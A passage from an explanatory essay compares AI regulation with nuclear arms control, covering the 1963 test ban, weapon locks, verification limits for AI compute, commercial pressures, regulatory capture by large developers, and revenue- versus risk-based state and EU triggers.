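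The treaty banned tests that each side could detect from a distance. It still allowed underground tests, which might have required inspectors to detect, and the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before. France and China refused to sign. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but the world's arsenals kept growing until 1986, when they reached about 70,000 warheads.

The United States needed no agreement to put locks on its nuclear weapons. In 1960 members of Congress visited American bases in Europe and found lightly guarded nuclear weapons on allied aircraft. Engineers developed a lock that kept a weapon from working without a code, and in June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered such locks for American weapons in Europe. Some officers worried that the locks would make the weapons harder to use in a crisis. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, later said that the Air Force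 had set the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles to all zeros so that nothing would slow a launch, but the Air Force denied it.

Control therefore came fastest where it also benefited the weapons' owner. A government that locks its own bombs loses little fighting strength and guards against accidents and theft. The AI measures so far follow the same pattern, and none requires anyone to build less. The Accord's audits and the laws' security duties help developers keep their own systems safe and secure, and the alert channel between Washington and Beijing resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in June 1963.

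The history also suggests that fear alone isn't enough for a treaty. Both governments understood in 1946 what the bomb could do, but neither could accept the order of steps the other proposed. By 1963 they had been through a crisis and found a limit they could check without inspectors. AI has no close equivalent to that limit yet. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. If negotiators needed another 18 years, they would reach an agreement in 2044, long after most of the dates developers expect for AGI.

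AI differs from nuclear weapons in several ways that make limits on it harder to pass. The leading AI models belong to companies, not governments, and are sold to millions of customers. The test ban threatened no company's main product, but a limit on AI training would hurt investors, suppliers and every business that expected a better model. Armies could also keep nuclear weapons for decades without using them, whereas developers have to use and improve their models to earn anything.

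In other ways, AI is easier to regulate than nuclear weapons. A government can regulate its own companies without a rival's permission. Businesses also use AI every day, so regulators can learn from small failures before a large one happens, which they cannot do with nuclear war.

Commercial AI resembles nuclear power stations more than it resembles bombs. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies, and the Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote and regulate the industry. Critics argued that promotion weakened safety, and Congress separated the two jobs in 1974. A government that wants its AI companies to win a race and also checks their safety has the same conflict of interest.

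### Whether oversight protects incumbents

Some critics think large developers welcome regulation because it keeps out smaller ones. Safety paperwork costs roughly the same whatever a company earns. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take 2% of revenue from a company earning $500 million, but 0.02% from one earning $50 billion. A large company can also afford to help write the rules.

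The state laws address much of this objection. Their revenue trigger exempts small companies from the most expensive duties, and California's legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening companies behind the frontier. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the three states use the same basic template, so a growing company doesn't have to learn three unrelated systems. But its costs may rise suddenly when its revenue passes $500 million.

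The objection is stronger against the Accord. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and smaller developers take no part in those meetings. If Congress later turned those standards into law, the law would be based on rules the largest companies wrote. A speed limit could protect those companies even more by preserving their lead.

Protecting incumbents from newcomers might make the race safer, though, because more labs mean more danger in Gan's model. Regulators would also have fewer companies to watch. But customers would pay more, and a few companies would hold more power over governments that already depended on them. If the rules kept newcomers out for good, each established company would also have more to gain from finishing first, since the winner could expect to keep its position longer.

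Regulators can avoid part of this trade-off by basing a company's duties on how dangerous its model is. Even a small company would then need strong safeguards if its model could help someone make a biological weapon, and a large company with a harmless model would need few. The EU's trigger comes closest to this approach, but it depends on tests that reliably measure danger, and even METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether Anthropic's models had crossed one of the company's own thresholds.
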